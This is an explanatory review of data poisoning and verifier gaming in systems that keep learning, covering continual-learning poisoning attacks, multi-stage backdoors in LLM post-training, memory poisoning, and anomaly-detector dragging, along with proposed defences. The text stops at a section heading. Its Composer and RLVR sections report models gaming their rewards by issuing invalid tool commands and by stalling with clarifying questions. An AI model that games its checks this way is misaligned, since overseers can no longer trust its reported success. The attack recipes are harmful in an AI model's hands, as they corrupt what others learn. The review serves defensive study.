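# Data Poisoning and Verifier Gaming in Continual and Test-Time Learning

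## How a system that keeps learning takes in new data, and where an attacker can act

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker manipulates a machine-learning system's behavior by supplying some of the examples it learns from. In the standard case, a developer collects a dataset, trains a model on it once and then freezes the model, so the attacker has to insert the bad examples before training starts. Other systems keep learning. Continual learning means training one model on data or tasks that arrive one after another, without starting afresh. Test-time learning means any change to a model's weights, statistics or memory based on the inputs it receives in use. In both cases, an attacker can poison the system for as long as it runs, and the data often comes from the system's users.

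Many of these systems use a verifier to decide whether to admit or reward each item of data. The verifier may be a simple filter, a vote among the model's own answers, a second model acting as judge, a suite of software tests or a proof checker. An attacker then needs items that pass the check and still do harm. Verifier gaming means producing items that satisfy a verifier without being correct, and a learner can do this to its own verifier without an attacker.

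### The loop

An item arrives: an image, a user's request, a web page, the record of a finished task. The verifier accepts it, rejects it or gives it a score. An update rule then changes something in the system, and the changed system meets the next item. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, write the update as

$$\theta_{t+1} = F(\theta_t, z_t),$$

where $\theta_t$ is the state of the learner at step $t$, $z_t$ is the item and $F$ is the update rule. A verifier that filters means that $F$ runs on accepted items only. (In reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some outputs over others, a rejection is not neutral. A low score can push the weights away from the rejected behaviour, so wrong rejections leave a mark too.) Because the old state appears on the right-hand side, the effect of one bad item can carry over into later steps.

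Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, built a small working prototype around Qwen3-8B, an open language model. The model attempts each scenario in a stream once. A verifier scores each attempt, and the scored record goes into a buffer. A parallel training process draws records from the buffer, updates a small set of add-on weights and loads them into the live server. Records stay in the buffer for a set number of updates, which makes learning more efficient but would also let a poisoned record influence the weights several times. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, describe a similar pattern across a whole field of methods, as a closed cycle of acquiring data, selecting it, training on it and refining the outputs, with automatic evaluation throughout.

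Systems differ in what their update rule changes. Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, updates its model's weights. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle that collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' sessions with Cursor's coding model, Composer, turns the users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights, tests for regressions and ships the new version, all in about five hours. In a live comparison, the rate at which the model's edits stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Users supply the data and, through their reactions, much of the reward signal. A hostile user could therefore influence both, though that user's sessions would be a very small part of the billions of tokens.

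A statistics update leaves the trained weights alone. Image classifiers have long done this with the running mean and variance of their normalisation layers, which, as the survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) explains, are not learned parameters. A recent and very bare example comes from Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues (2025), in *NEO*. Late in the network, a classifier turns each picture into a vector, its embedding. Fog or blur shifts all the embeddings by a largely common amount, so NEO keeps a running average $\mu$ of the embeddings it meets and subtracts it. For batch number $i$ the rule is

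$$\mu \leftarrow \frac{i-1}{i}\,\mu + \frac{1}{i}\,\mathrm{Avg}(h(B)),$$

with $h(B)$ the embeddings of the batch. One batch of 64 pictures raised accuracy on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of corrupted photographs, from 55.6% to 59.2%. NEO has no verifier at all, and everything goes into the average. The arithmetic gives some protection anyway, since the hundredth batch carries only a hundredth of the weight. But Murphy and colleagues also offer a variant for changing conditions, which replaces $1/i$ with a constant. There the newest batch always has the same pull, so the version that can follow the weather is also the one that an attacker can move at any time.

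Memory updates are the third kind. In May 2026 Anthropic added a feature called "dreaming" to its service for running AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools); SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents 'dream'* (2026) reported the launch on May 6. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), a scheduled process reviews past sessions and stored memories, extracts patterns and rewrites the memory. Developers choose whether the changes take effect automatically or only after a person reviews them. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes the memories as files that several agents can share, with an audit log and the option to roll back changes. Changes to files are much easier to inspect and undo than changes to weights, but sharing the files means a bad entry can reach agents that never processed the item it came from.

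### The attacker

The US standards agency, NIST (2025), classifies attacks by the attacker's capabilities, knowledge and goals. Its definition of data poisoning covers two capabilities, inserting training samples and modifying existing ones. Early theoretical work often assumed that the attacker could modify existing samples. In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018), the attacker can rewrite up to $K$ items anywhere in the stream. In *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019), the attacker can intercept each item and alter it, subject to a penalty.

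In most deployed systems, an attacker is more likely to be able to add data than to edit other people's records, since editing them would require having already broken in. The attacker in *Zombie Agents* (2026) only publishes content that an agent may later read. In *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (2026), the attacker adds at most $B$ practice tasks to the pool from which an agent learns, but also writes their reference answers, and so controls part of the standard for judging correctness. The attacker in *SkillPoison* (2026) cannot fabricate results, but chooses which verified, successful runs the agent learns from and may attach notes to them.

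Attackers are grouped by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows it completely, including the training data, and in Wang and Chaudhuri's work also knows any defences in place. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing and uses the system as any customer would, as in *Zombie Agents*. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge. The one in *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* knows how the agent updates itself and has the original tasks, but cannot see the underlying model or the skills the agent has formed. White-box assumptions look unrealistic for a live product, but NIST studies them because they test a system against the worst case, and a defence that holds there should hold against weaker attackers.

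The attacker's share of the data is given either as a count, such as $K$ or $B$, or as a rate. Bose and colleagues poison each arriving item with a fixed probability $\epsilon$ and test values from 1% to 5%. This rate applies to the data that arrives, and the attacker's share of the data that gets learned can be quite different after a verifier filters it. A strict verifier can increase that share if it rejects mainly honest items. Suppose that 1% of arriving items are the attacker's and all of them pass because they were designed to, while the verifier admits only a tenth of honest items. The attacker's share of the admitted data is then $0.01/(0.01 + 0.099)$, or about 9%.

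An attacker may want general failure (which NIST calls an availability breakdown), a wrong output on a few chosen inputs, or a backdoor, meaning behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears in the input. A backdoor requires some control over inputs both during learning, to plant the behaviour, and afterwards, to set it off. When a system keeps learning, an attack can also affect later tasks and sessions. *Catastrophic Learning* (2026) extends the usual goal of destroying old knowledge to include making the model learn future tasks less well. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that in agents that store what they learn, an attack delivered in one session can persist with no further access.

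### Why watching helps

A static attacker corrupts a dataset once, before training. Bose and colleagues contrast this with a dynamic attacker, who sees how the learner has changed so far and picks the next poisoned example accordingly. One of their test cases, a simple linear classifier with weights $\theta$, shows why this should matter. Write $z$ for an example's features multiplied by its label, $+1$ or $-1$. The learner takes a step towards $z$ only if $\theta \cdot z \le 1$, meaning that the model either misclassifies the example or classifies it correctly by a margin of at most 1. Once a poisoned example exceeds that margin, further copies of it have no effect, but a fixed batch of poison keeps supplying them. An attacker who can see $\theta$ can switch to an example that still changes the model, and return to the old one when honest data has reversed its effect.

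Zhang and colleagues turn this into a procedure borrowed from industrial control. The attacker plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first, looks at the result and plans again. This attacker does not know what data will come next but can estimate it from the data already seen, so the attack can improve as it runs. The loss from using an estimate is at most proportional to the estimate's error, and when the stream draws on a finite dataset, their bound on that loss shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of items seen.

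An attacker who knows a deterministic learner and the entire future stream can plan the whole attack in advance, and gains nothing from watching as training proceeds. Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker has this knowledge, so their experiments measure the value of knowing the order of the data rather than the value of reacting to it. On streams of 400 examples, attacks built for the stream did considerably better than an offline method that placed its poison at random positions. When only the final classifier mattered, the best positions were near the end of the stream for a learner with a constant or slowly falling learning rate, and near the start for one whose rate fell quickly. Real attackers seldom know this much in advance, and they make up for it by watching.

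Bose and colleagues concede that giving the attacker a full view of the learner may seem unrealistic. They defend it as a worst case because they aim to prove an upper limit on the damage, which they do for some simple learners. A partial view may be enough for many purposes. Delivering the data slowly also helps the attacker. The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that harmful items fed to a learner one by one are much harder to detect than a whole dataset filtered all at once, and that developers no longer curate what a model learns after release.

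The defender can also adapt. In Fallah and colleagues' experiment, a second model kept revising its messages to make the first break its rules. Before any learning, this cut the first model's compliance from 54.3% to 27.2%. After continual training with the best of three algorithms, compliance across all the scenarios was 75.2%. The second model tried to elicit bad answers and did not try to corrupt the learning itself, so the result is encouraging about reactive opponents in general but provides little evidence about poisoning.

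### Three ways a check fails

The simplest failure is that the verifier accepts an item that is wrong by the standard it is meant to check. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give the example of code that passes the available tests but fails on inputs the tests don't cover. (RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, trains a language model by rewarding answers that an automatic verifier accepts.) Filters that admit an input when the model is confident about it have the same weakness because, as *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) notes, a confident prediction can be wrong.

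A second problem with confidence filters is that the confidence comes from the model being updated, so the filter drifts as the model learns. EATA, one of the methods compared in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026), uses an image classifier's own confidence to select reliable samples for updating it. If a few bad updates make the model confidently wrong about something, similar bad samples will look reliable. Votes over a model's own answers have the same weakness, but a proof checker does not, because its rules stay the same as the model learns. Adaptation can also go badly wrong without an attacker. *The Batch Size Can Be One* found that recent methods collapsed on foggy images in up to two thirds of a hundred runs, although that figure does not show how much drifting filters contributed.

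The remaining failure can occur even when every verdict is correct. A clean-label poison is a correctly labelled or correctly solved item that does harm only through what the learner generalises from it. (NIST uses the term a little differently, for attacks where the attacker does not control the labels.) *OEP* (2026) describes an ordinary user who submits true but highly unusual problems with their solutions. The validator correctly passes them, and the agent then condenses them into a general rule. For example, a shop's AI assistant might store the record of a refund properly given without a receipt on the day the till was broken, and conclude that refunds need no receipts.

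These failures need different fixes. A more accurate verifier lets fewer errors through, and one that doesn't depend on any part of the learner can't drift along with it. Neither change helps with the refund, because the verdict there was already correct.

### When the learner games its own check

The gaming described so far comes from outside the model, but it can also arise from the model's own outputs. In RLVR the model trains on answers it writes itself, so a wrong answer that passes the verifier is rewarded and becomes more likely. Moya and colleagues split the probability of acceptance into a correct part and an erroneous part, $p = p_G + p_H$. Training raises $p$ regardless of which part grows, so the reward can rise while correctness falls.

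Jackson and colleagues describe two cases from Composer in which the problem was mainly that some behaviour went unjudged. Their pipeline originally discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid tool command. Discarded examples could not be penalised, so training favoured invalid commands on tasks the model was likely to fail. The team fixed this by counting such commands as failures. Later, the model began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward did not penalise it for code it had not written. The team noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward.

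They also argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulation, and that if the reward truly captures what users want, optimizing it produces a better model. The conclusion follows from the condition, but gaming puts the condition in doubt, and in their two cases the reward did not capture what users wanted.

Unlike an outside attacker, who has a purpose and usually limited resources, the learner has no purpose in this sense, but it makes an enormous number of attempts, and training reinforces whichever ones earn reward. Access controls can keep an outsider away from the training loop, but they don't help against the learner, because it has to be part of the loop.

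### A small error rate and many tries

Suppose a verifier accepts every correct item and 2% of incorrect ones. If 50 of 1,000 ordinary submissions are incorrect, it accepts the 950 correct items and about one incorrect one. The error rate falls from 5% to roughly 0.1%, and the remaining error isn't biased in any particular direction, so it is harmless for most purposes.

Now let an attacker submit 100 wrong items, each with an independent 2% chance. All of them fail with probability $0.98^{100}$, about 13%, so the chance that at least one gets through is

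$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87.$$

Thirty-five tries give the attacker a better than even chance of success. Cutting the verifier's error rate from 2% to 0.2% mostly just delays an attacker who can easily submit many times. The chance of success over 100 tries falls to 18%, but over 1,000 tries it is 86%.

The word "independent" matters here because sending the same item a hundred times to a verifier that always gives the same answer amounts to one try. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), drawing on earlier work, also stresses that verifier errors are systematic, and that their pattern affects the outcome of training more than their overall rate does. Suppose a verifier accepts every wrong item of one rare type, which makes up 2% of the possibilities, and no other wrong items. An attacker picking types at random still has an 87% chance of a hit within 100 tries. If the attacker can see which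 item passed, they have found the type, and every later submission of it will pass too.

How much an attacker gains from one poisoned input depends on the update rule. One odd picture among thousands barely changes a running average, but an attacker may need only one false record in a shared memory.

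## Poisoning a model that learns a sequence of tasks

If a continual learner has no verifier, an attacker has no check to get past, but the model may have already finished training on the task the attacker wants to damage. Poisoning a new task's data can still damage performance on the earlier one, because the model stores everything it has learned in one set of weights.

### Forgetting and its remedies

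When a neural network trains on a second task, each step changes the weights to reduce errors on that task's data alone. Accuracy on the first task can then drop sharply, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Han, Choi and colleagues (2022) give a mild example in *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning*. They trained a network on five versions of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, one after another, with the pixels in each version shuffled in a different fixed order. Without protection against forgetting, the network ended with 95.2% accuracy on the last version and 80.6% on the first.

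One remedy penalises changes to the weights that mattered for earlier tasks. In the form that Umer and Polikar (2021), in *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models*, use, the learner minimises

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \lambda \sum_i I_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2,$$

where $\theta_i^*$ is the value of weight $i$ after the previous task, $I_i$ is an estimate of that weight's importance and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and synaptic intelligence (SI) are two such methods, and they differ mainly in how they compute $I_i$. On the shuffled digits, EWC raised final accuracy on the first version to 90.3%.

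The other remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data. Some systems store real examples, while others train a generator to imitate them. Systems that use a generator typically give the new data a weight of $1/t$ at task $t$ and the imitations a weight of $1 - 1/t$.

Both remedies substitute for old data that the learner no longer has, and each leaves an attacker some room. The penalty discourages changes to important weights but doesn't directly constrain the model's answers on old tasks. A large enough gain on the new data will outweigh the penalty, and the learner has no old examples on which to measure the effect. Han and colleagues point out that once the old data is gone, the trainer can check only accuracy on the current task. The penalty can also preserve a poisoned association, because once the model has learned it, the weights that carry it count as important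 and the penalty discourages later training from changing them. Generative replay has a similar weakness, since the old model labels the generated examples and any mistakes an attacker has taught it become training labels in the next round.

### The early attacks

The attacks from 2021 to 2023 are dated and were run on small networks and small images, but the basic methods carry over.

Umer and Polikar planted a backdoor that targets a model's first task without changing that task's training data. They used rotated MNIST, where each of five tasks shows the ten digits turned by a different angle. Their attacker adds a faint pattern, invisible to people, to 1% of the training images in tasks two to five and labels those images as zeros. The model learns that the pattern means zero and applies this to the first task's digits too. Accuracy on first-task images fell from 88.2% to 9.7% under EWC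 and from 95.5% to 11.6% under generative replay, while accuracy on the other four tasks changed little. Replay offers some protection because it keeps showing the model clean images of the first task. To overcome this, the attacker had to take images from the first task, add the pattern to them and put them in the later tasks' data.

The term "targeted forgetting" overstates the result. In the attacked condition, every first-task test image except the real zeros carried the pattern. A model can fail that test and still classify ordinary first-task images well, so the results show that the backdoor affects an old task, but not that the model forgot it.

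Han and colleagues did produce real forgetting, but under much stronger assumptions. Their attacker has the current model and the training data of every task, and trains a second network to add slight noise to the new task's images. The procedure simulates the victim's training, including the penalty, and adjusts the noise to raise the error on one chosen old task while keeping the model's outputs on the others steady. On the shuffled digits, accuracy on the first task fell from 90.3% to 60.1% under EWC and from 91.0% to 51.9% under SI, while every other task stayed above 93%. Random noise lowered accuracy on the first task by at most four points. The method worked much less cleanly on split MNIST, where each task is a different pair of digits, though the models already performed poorly there without an attack.

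A cruder way to erase a task is label flipping: copy examples of the old task into the new task's data with wrong labels, so that each one pushes the weights towards wrong answers on the old task. Such examples look out of place, however. Liu and Ditzler (2023), in *PACOL*, kept the push and removed the wrong labels. PACOL starts with images that belong to the new task and have correct labels, then alters their pixels within a small bound until

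$$\nabla_\theta L(x_{\text{new}}^{\text{adv}},\, y_{\text{new}}) \approx \nabla_\theta L(x_{\text{old}},\, y_{\text{wrong}}).$$

The left side is the gradient from an altered new image with its true label, and the right side is the gradient from a mislabelled old image. If the two gradients match, training on the altered image changes the weights just as training on the mislabelled one would.

In practice the match is loose, and PACOL is much weaker than label flipping. When poison made up 5% of the data in the last two of five tasks and the victim used generative replay, PACOL cut accuracy on the first task of split MNIST from 87.1% to 65.7%, while label flipping cut it to 4.3%. On split SVHN, which uses photographs of house numbers, PACOL cut accuracy from 71.0% to 59.8% and label flipping cut it to 14.7%. On split CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, PACOL cut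 accuracy by less than three points. Knowing the victim's weights made surprisingly little difference. An attacker working from a substitute model cut accuracy on split MNIST to 63.7%, slightly lower than the white-box attacker did.

PACOL's advantage over label flipping is stealth. In one test on two rotated digits, a simple distance filter at its most aggressive setting caught 98.5% of the label-flipped images but only 7.8% of PACOL's.

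### One task and no inside knowledge

These attackers all use data from more than one task, and some also need the victim's model or a copy of it. *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who, like one data vendor among several, supplies the data for a single task. This attacker never sees the other tasks or the model and doesn't know when the trainer will use the data.

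The attacker has too little information to optimise anything, so they only blur the pictures and leave the labels correct. A uniform attack blurs every class in the task. A "bait" attack blurs only half the classes, so blur becomes an easy cue for telling classes apart, and the network learns it instead of the objects. The main target was learning without forgetting (LwF), a method that penalises changes in the model's answers rather than in its weights. The table gives its final accuracy over all tasks.

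| Dataset and poisoned task | No attack | All classes blurred | Half the classes blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, third of five | 60.5% | 57.8% | 46.0% |
| CIFAR-100, fourth of six | 48.8% | 39.1% | 39.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet, fourth of six | 41.3% | 29.7% | 35.1% |

Much of the accuracy loss was on tasks other than the poisoned one. On CIFAR-10, the bait attack lowered accuracy by 18.5 points on earlier tasks and 13.7 on later ones. Adding the same blurred images to ordinary training, where the model learns all classes together, did not lower accuracy on the other classes. On CIFAR-100, EWC's overall accuracy fell by only one to three points, but it started at 33.9%.

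Stronger protection of old knowledge didn't protect it from the poison. As Pawlak and colleagues raised LwF's penalty from 1 to 10, the relative drop on past tasks grew from 3.1 to 7.1, while the drop on future tasks shrank from 12.6 to 7.4. (Part of the reason may be that the stronger penalty gave the past tasks more accuracy to lose.)

The attack must corrupt nearly the whole task. Blurring 80% of the images in the chosen classes did far less damage than blurring all of them, and very mild blur did almost nothing. A buffer of 2,000 stored examples entirely prevented harm to other tasks. Pawlak and colleagues acknowledge that this protection is somewhat artificial, because everything already in the buffer is clean when the attacker can poison only one task.

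A trainer who monitors accuracy is likely to miss the attack, since the validation images come from the same blurred delivery. The proposed defence instead saves a copy of the model before each task and, after training, measures how far the average activations in each layer have moved. If the movement builds up across the layers faster than it did on a task known to be clean, the trainer restores the saved copy and skips the task. The best of five thresholds caught 85% of uniform attacks and 70% of bait attacks, with false alarms on about 2% of clean tasks.

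At those rates, the defence would help but still miss three in ten bait attacks. If 8% of tasks carried such an attack, about a quarter of the tasks the defence discarded would be clean. The method also needs a clean task early on to set its threshold. On CIFAR-10, poisoning the first task did the most lasting damage, although trainers usually have more control over that task.

### When no defence can work

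Experiments like these can't show whether a better defence exists. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, approach that question as a zero-sum game, in which every gain for one side is an equal loss for the other. At each task the attacker chooses how to perturb the data and the defender chooses the penalty, a matrix $H_t$ that sets how strongly the model resists moving in each direction. The learner then picks the weights $w$ that minimise

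$$\bar{L}_t(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(w - w_{t-1})^\top H_t\,(w - w_{t-1}),$$

where $\bar{L}_t$ is the average loss on the task's data and $w_{t-1}$ stands for the weights after the previous task. The defender succeeds if the excess risk, meaning the extra error compared with the best possible model, shrinks to zero as the number of tasks $T$ grows.

The outcome depends on how many tasks the attacker poisons, how large each perturbation can be, and whether the perturbations shift the data in a consistent direction or average to zero. If the attacker poisons a fixed proportion of all tasks, no choice of penalty can guarantee success against consistent shifts, even small ones. The same holds for perturbations that average to zero if their permitted size grows at least in proportion to $T$.

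The proof of the first result fits in a few lines. Let the model be a single number, let the truth be $w^*$, and let every task supply one noisy reading of $w^*$. Any learner of this kind takes a weighted average of its old estimate and the new reading, with weight $c_t$ on the old one. The attacker adds the same amount $\Delta$ to every reading. Starting from $w_0$, the expected error after $T$ tasks is

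$$\Delta + (w_0 - w^* - \Delta)\prod_{t=1}^{T} c_t.$$

The defender controls only the $c_t$. If their product shrinks to zero, the error settles at $\Delta$. If it doesn't, part of the starting error always remains, even with no attacker. The second result holds because averaging $T$ readings reduces the variance of the noise by a factor of $T$ at most, so an attacker whose noise variance grows with $T$ cancels the benefit.

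Hu and Duan state the limit for any fixed proportion of poisoned tasks, but in their proof the attacker poisons every task. It is hard to see how any learner could defend against that, since the data looks exactly like an unpoisoned stream with a different truth. If the attacker poisoned only a tenth of the tasks, say, a learner that stored one estimate per task and took the median could keep its error to a fraction of the ordinary noise, however large $\Delta$ was. The theorem does not cover such a learner. Its error would not vanish either, but a certificate only needs a proven upper bound on the damage.

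For attackers who poison only a few tasks, with perturbations of any size, Hu and Duan propose comparing consecutive updates. A single large update is ambiguous. It may be a bad task dragging a good model away, or a good task pulling a corrupted model back. Write $u_t = w_t - w_{t-1}$ for the update at task $t$. Their score is

$$s_t = \lVert P_t u_t - Q_t u_{t-1} \rVert,$$

with the matrices $P_t$ and $Q_t$ chosen so that the influence of the older model $w_{t-2}$ cancels. What remains depends on the last two tasks. If the score jumps well above its recent average, the defender discards both and returns to $w_{t-2}$. For linear models and an attacker who changes only labels, the final error is at most proportional to $K^2/T$, where $K$ is the number of poisoned tasks.

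In tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the method detected all ten attacks in a sequence of a hundred tasks, and on CIFAR-100 accuracy stayed comparable to that of an unattacked model. With ten poisoned tasks in a hundred, $K^2/T$ equals 1, so the theorem provides little support in this case and the evidence comes from the experiment. The attack was also not subtle, since on CIFAR-100 it added 10 to each of the 768 features describing an image.

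Discarding suspicious tasks makes no sense when nearly all of them are poisoned, so the second defence instead handles frequent perturbations that are limited in size and average out to zero. These do the most damage when the attacker concentrates them in the direction where the data leaves the model most sensitive. The defence adjusts the penalty in each direction until the most exposed directions are equally sensitive, so the attacker gains nothing by concentrating on one of them. This defence learned faster than EWC on CIFAR-100 when every task was open to attack. The replay method iCaRL had beaten EWC when attacks were rare, but it did much worse here, where its stored clean examples could not replace a penalty.

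### Language models

Developers often keep a language model current by continuing its next-word training on newer text, which is called continual pre-training. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) tested whether repeated falsehoods in that text can replace facts the model already has. They paired each fact with a plausible false version and wrote both in several styles, such as news reports and forum posts. They then trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on texts about 52 such pairs. The poison ratio is the share of training texts that state the false version.

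At a ratio of 10%, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. This rose to 27–33% at a ratio of 50%, and at 90% and 100% it exceeded 55% for every model size, peaking at about 64% in the largest model. The share of unclear answers changed little, so the false answers mostly replaced correct ones. Preferences stayed flat over long stretches of training and then flipped quickly. With fully poisoned data, a visible shift came after about 1,000 steps of a 12,000-step run. A trainer who checks the model only occasionally could see nothing wrong at one check and a flipped fact at the next.

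The strongest effects therefore need text in which nearly every statement about a fact is false, and the training data contained only these facts. A real update would dilute them with much other material. An attacker might still supply most of the new text about an obscure subject, but in these tests falsehoods about specialised facts had less effect than falsehoods about common ones. The training also caused wider damage that a developer would probably notice. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell severely, and after more than 1,000 steps the models' justifications for their false answers degenerated into loops and fragments.

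Language models are also trained in stages after pre-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on sample answers. A later stage uses pairs of better and worse answers, either to train the model directly, as in direct preference optimisation (DPO), or to train a reward model whose scores guide reinforcement learning with an algorithm called PPO. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests when a trigger appears, and followed it through these stages.

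Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples in SFT gave an attack success rate above 90%. Clean DPO or PPO training afterwards brought the rate close to zero but did not remove the backdoor. In the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, SFT poison alone had no effect after clean DPO, even at 4%. Poisoning 1.5% of the DPO pairs alone succeeded 92.8% of the time, and poisoning 0.5% in SFT together with 1% in DPO succeeded every time. The SFT and DPO percentages refer to different datasets (0.5% of the refusal examples is about 22 items), so they don't add up to a common budget, and the DPO attack was already effective by itself. PPO is a better example of weak attacks combining. SFT poison and reward-model poison each achieved little alone, but together they produced a strong backdoor in the larger models, but not in the smallest one. Entries in an agent's memory that are harmless individually can also be harmful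 in combination.

The main experiments by Sanderson and colleagues use the same trigger at every stage, which requires either a single attacker or careful coordination, though they describe the setup as collaboration between attackers. When they gave each stage a different trigger, as uncoordinated attackers would, the later stage's poison dominated and the SFT trigger had little or no effect. Clean training between poisoned stages also weakened the attack. A clean DPO stage after SFT poisoning suppressed the backdoor so thoroughly that poisoning the reward model could not revive it.

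## Filters that accept whatever resembles past data

The oldest kind of check accepts a new item if it is close to the data the learner already holds. Some network intrusion detectors work this way. They learn what normal traffic looks like and raise an alarm at anything far from it. They also keep updating their model of normal traffic, because traffic changes with the time of day and the software in use. An attacker can exploit those updates by first sending harmless requests that shift the model until a malicious request fits it. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) calculates how many harmless requests this takes.

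### Dragging the centre

Kloft and Laskov's detector turns each request into a point in space. It stores a centre $c$, which starts as the mean of $n$ normal points, and a fixed radius $r$. If a new point $x$ is within $r$ of the centre, the detector accepts it and includes it in the mean. Otherwise it discards the point. The attacker wants the detector to accept a point $A$ outside the radius, and can add points but can't change existing ones. Kloft and Laskov assume the attacker knows the centre at every step, since anyone who can watch the same traffic can estimate it closely.

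Suppose first that the detector remembers everything and that the attacker sends all the new traffic. The $i$-th attack point joins $n + i - 1$ others, so it moves the centre by

$$c_i - c_{i-1} = \frac{x_i - c_{i-1}}{n+i}.$$

A point farther from the centre moves it more, but the detector ignores any point more than $r$ away. The best attack point therefore lies on the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of $A$. If $a$ is the unit vector from the starting centre towards $A$, the attacker sends $x_i = c_{i-1} + r a$. The accepted region moves with its centre, so the detector will then accept a point slightly farther out that it would previously have rejected.

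Let $D_i$ be the distance the centre has moved towards $A$, measured in radii. Each attack point adds $1/(n+i)$, which gives

$$D_i = \sum_{k=1}^{i} \frac{1}{n+k} \le \ln\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right).$$

(The sum is less than the area under the curve $1/x$ between $n$ and $n+i$.) Shifting the centre by $D$ radii therefore takes at least $n(e^D - 1)$ points. With $n = 1{,}000$, a shift of two radii takes about 6,390 points and a shift of four takes about 53,600.

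Unlimited memory makes a detector hard to drag, but it also makes the detector slow to follow honest changes. Designers therefore often keep the number of points fixed at $n$ and remove something whenever a new point comes in. In the version that is easiest to analyse, the detector removes one point's worth of the current mean. Every new point then has weight $1/n$, however long the detector has been running, and

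$$D_i = \frac{i}{n}.$$

Shifting the mean by two radii now takes 2,000 points, and shifting it by four takes 4,000. Removing a random point gives the same result on average. Removing the oldest point is worse for the defender, because the early points lie near the starting centre and keep the mean close to it. By the same arithmetic, a shift of two radii then takes only about 1,160 points.

Another option is to remove the stored point nearest to the new one, which preserves the variety of the stored data. In simulations with 100 stored points, the shift still grew in proportion to the number of attack points. This rule did about as well as unlimited memory when the data had only a few dimensions, but worse than removing the mean when the data had many.

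As with NEO's variant for changing conditions, forgetting old data lets such a system adapt but also makes it easy to drag. The number of points an attacker needs grows only in proportion to the window size. With 10,000 points in the window, dragging the detector two radii takes 20,000 points, and the detector also needs ten times as much honest data to follow a real change.

The advantage of unlimited memory also depends on how far the attacker has to move the centre. Kloft and Laskov tested their analysis on web requests recorded over ten days at a research institute, with 20 known exploits as the malicious requests. The exploits lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the accepted region. With 1,000 stored points, a shift of 0.18 radii takes 180 attack points under a fixed window and about 197 under unlimited memory, so unlimited memory would hardly have helped. In a test with a window of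 250 requests and the nearest-point rule, attackers got their exploits accepted after overwriting between 2% and 35% of the window.

### When honest traffic pulls back

An attacker rarely controls all the traffic. Suppose that each arriving point is the attacker's with probability $\nu$ and honest otherwise, and that the detector has a fixed window and removes the mean. An attack point pushes the centre forward by $1/n$ of a radius. Honest points are centred on the starting position, so on average each one pulls the centre back by $D/n$. The expected shift therefore follows

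$$E(D_{i+1}) = E(D_i) + \frac{1}{n}\bigl[\nu - (1-\nu)\,E(D_i)\bigr].$$

The push stays constant while the pull grows with the shift, and the two balance at

$$D = \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}.$$

With $\nu = 0.1$, the expected shift levels off at about 0.11 radii, however long the attacker continues. For a shift of two radii, the attacker would have to supply two thirds of all traffic. The limit does not depend on the window size $n$, so a larger window slows the attack but does not reduce the eventual shift.

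A shift of 0.11 radii is small, but it would have been enough for five of the 20 exploits. The attacker needed to control about 5.5% of traffic for the easiest exploit and about 15.2% for the hardest. The formula was accurate in simulation, where the attack for the hardest exploit succeeded with 16% of traffic and failed with 14%. Kloft and Laskov argue that such shares would be very hard to generate on a busy site. They would be much easier to generate on a quiet one.

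The limit rests on the assumption that the detector accepts every honest point, however far its centre has moved. A real detector would reject some of them. As the accepted region moves towards $A$, it leaves out honest points on the opposite side, which would have pulled the centre back the most. When Kloft and Laskov drop the assumption, the drift speeds up as the detector rejects honest points.

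Their remedy is an alarm. If the detector rejects more than a fraction $\alpha$ of honest points, it returns to a safe earlier state. The expected shift then stays below

$$\frac{\nu + \alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)},$$

provided that honest data is spread symmetrically around the starting centre along the direction of attack. For $\nu = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.005$ this is about 0.117, only slightly above the earlier limit.

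$\alpha$ is hard to measure on live traffic. In their experiments, Kloft and Laskov estimated it on 500 requests that they knew to be normal. In live use, only the overall rejection rate is available, and a rise could mean an attack or an honest change in traffic. They suggest storing new data for a period, such as a day, before learning from it. This gives a larger sample but doesn't reveal which of the rejected requests were honest. If the alarm only counts rejections, an attacker can also set it off with obvious junk and stop the detector from adapting. The alarm therefore works best with a set of examples that someone has already checked.

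### Poison placed inside the limits

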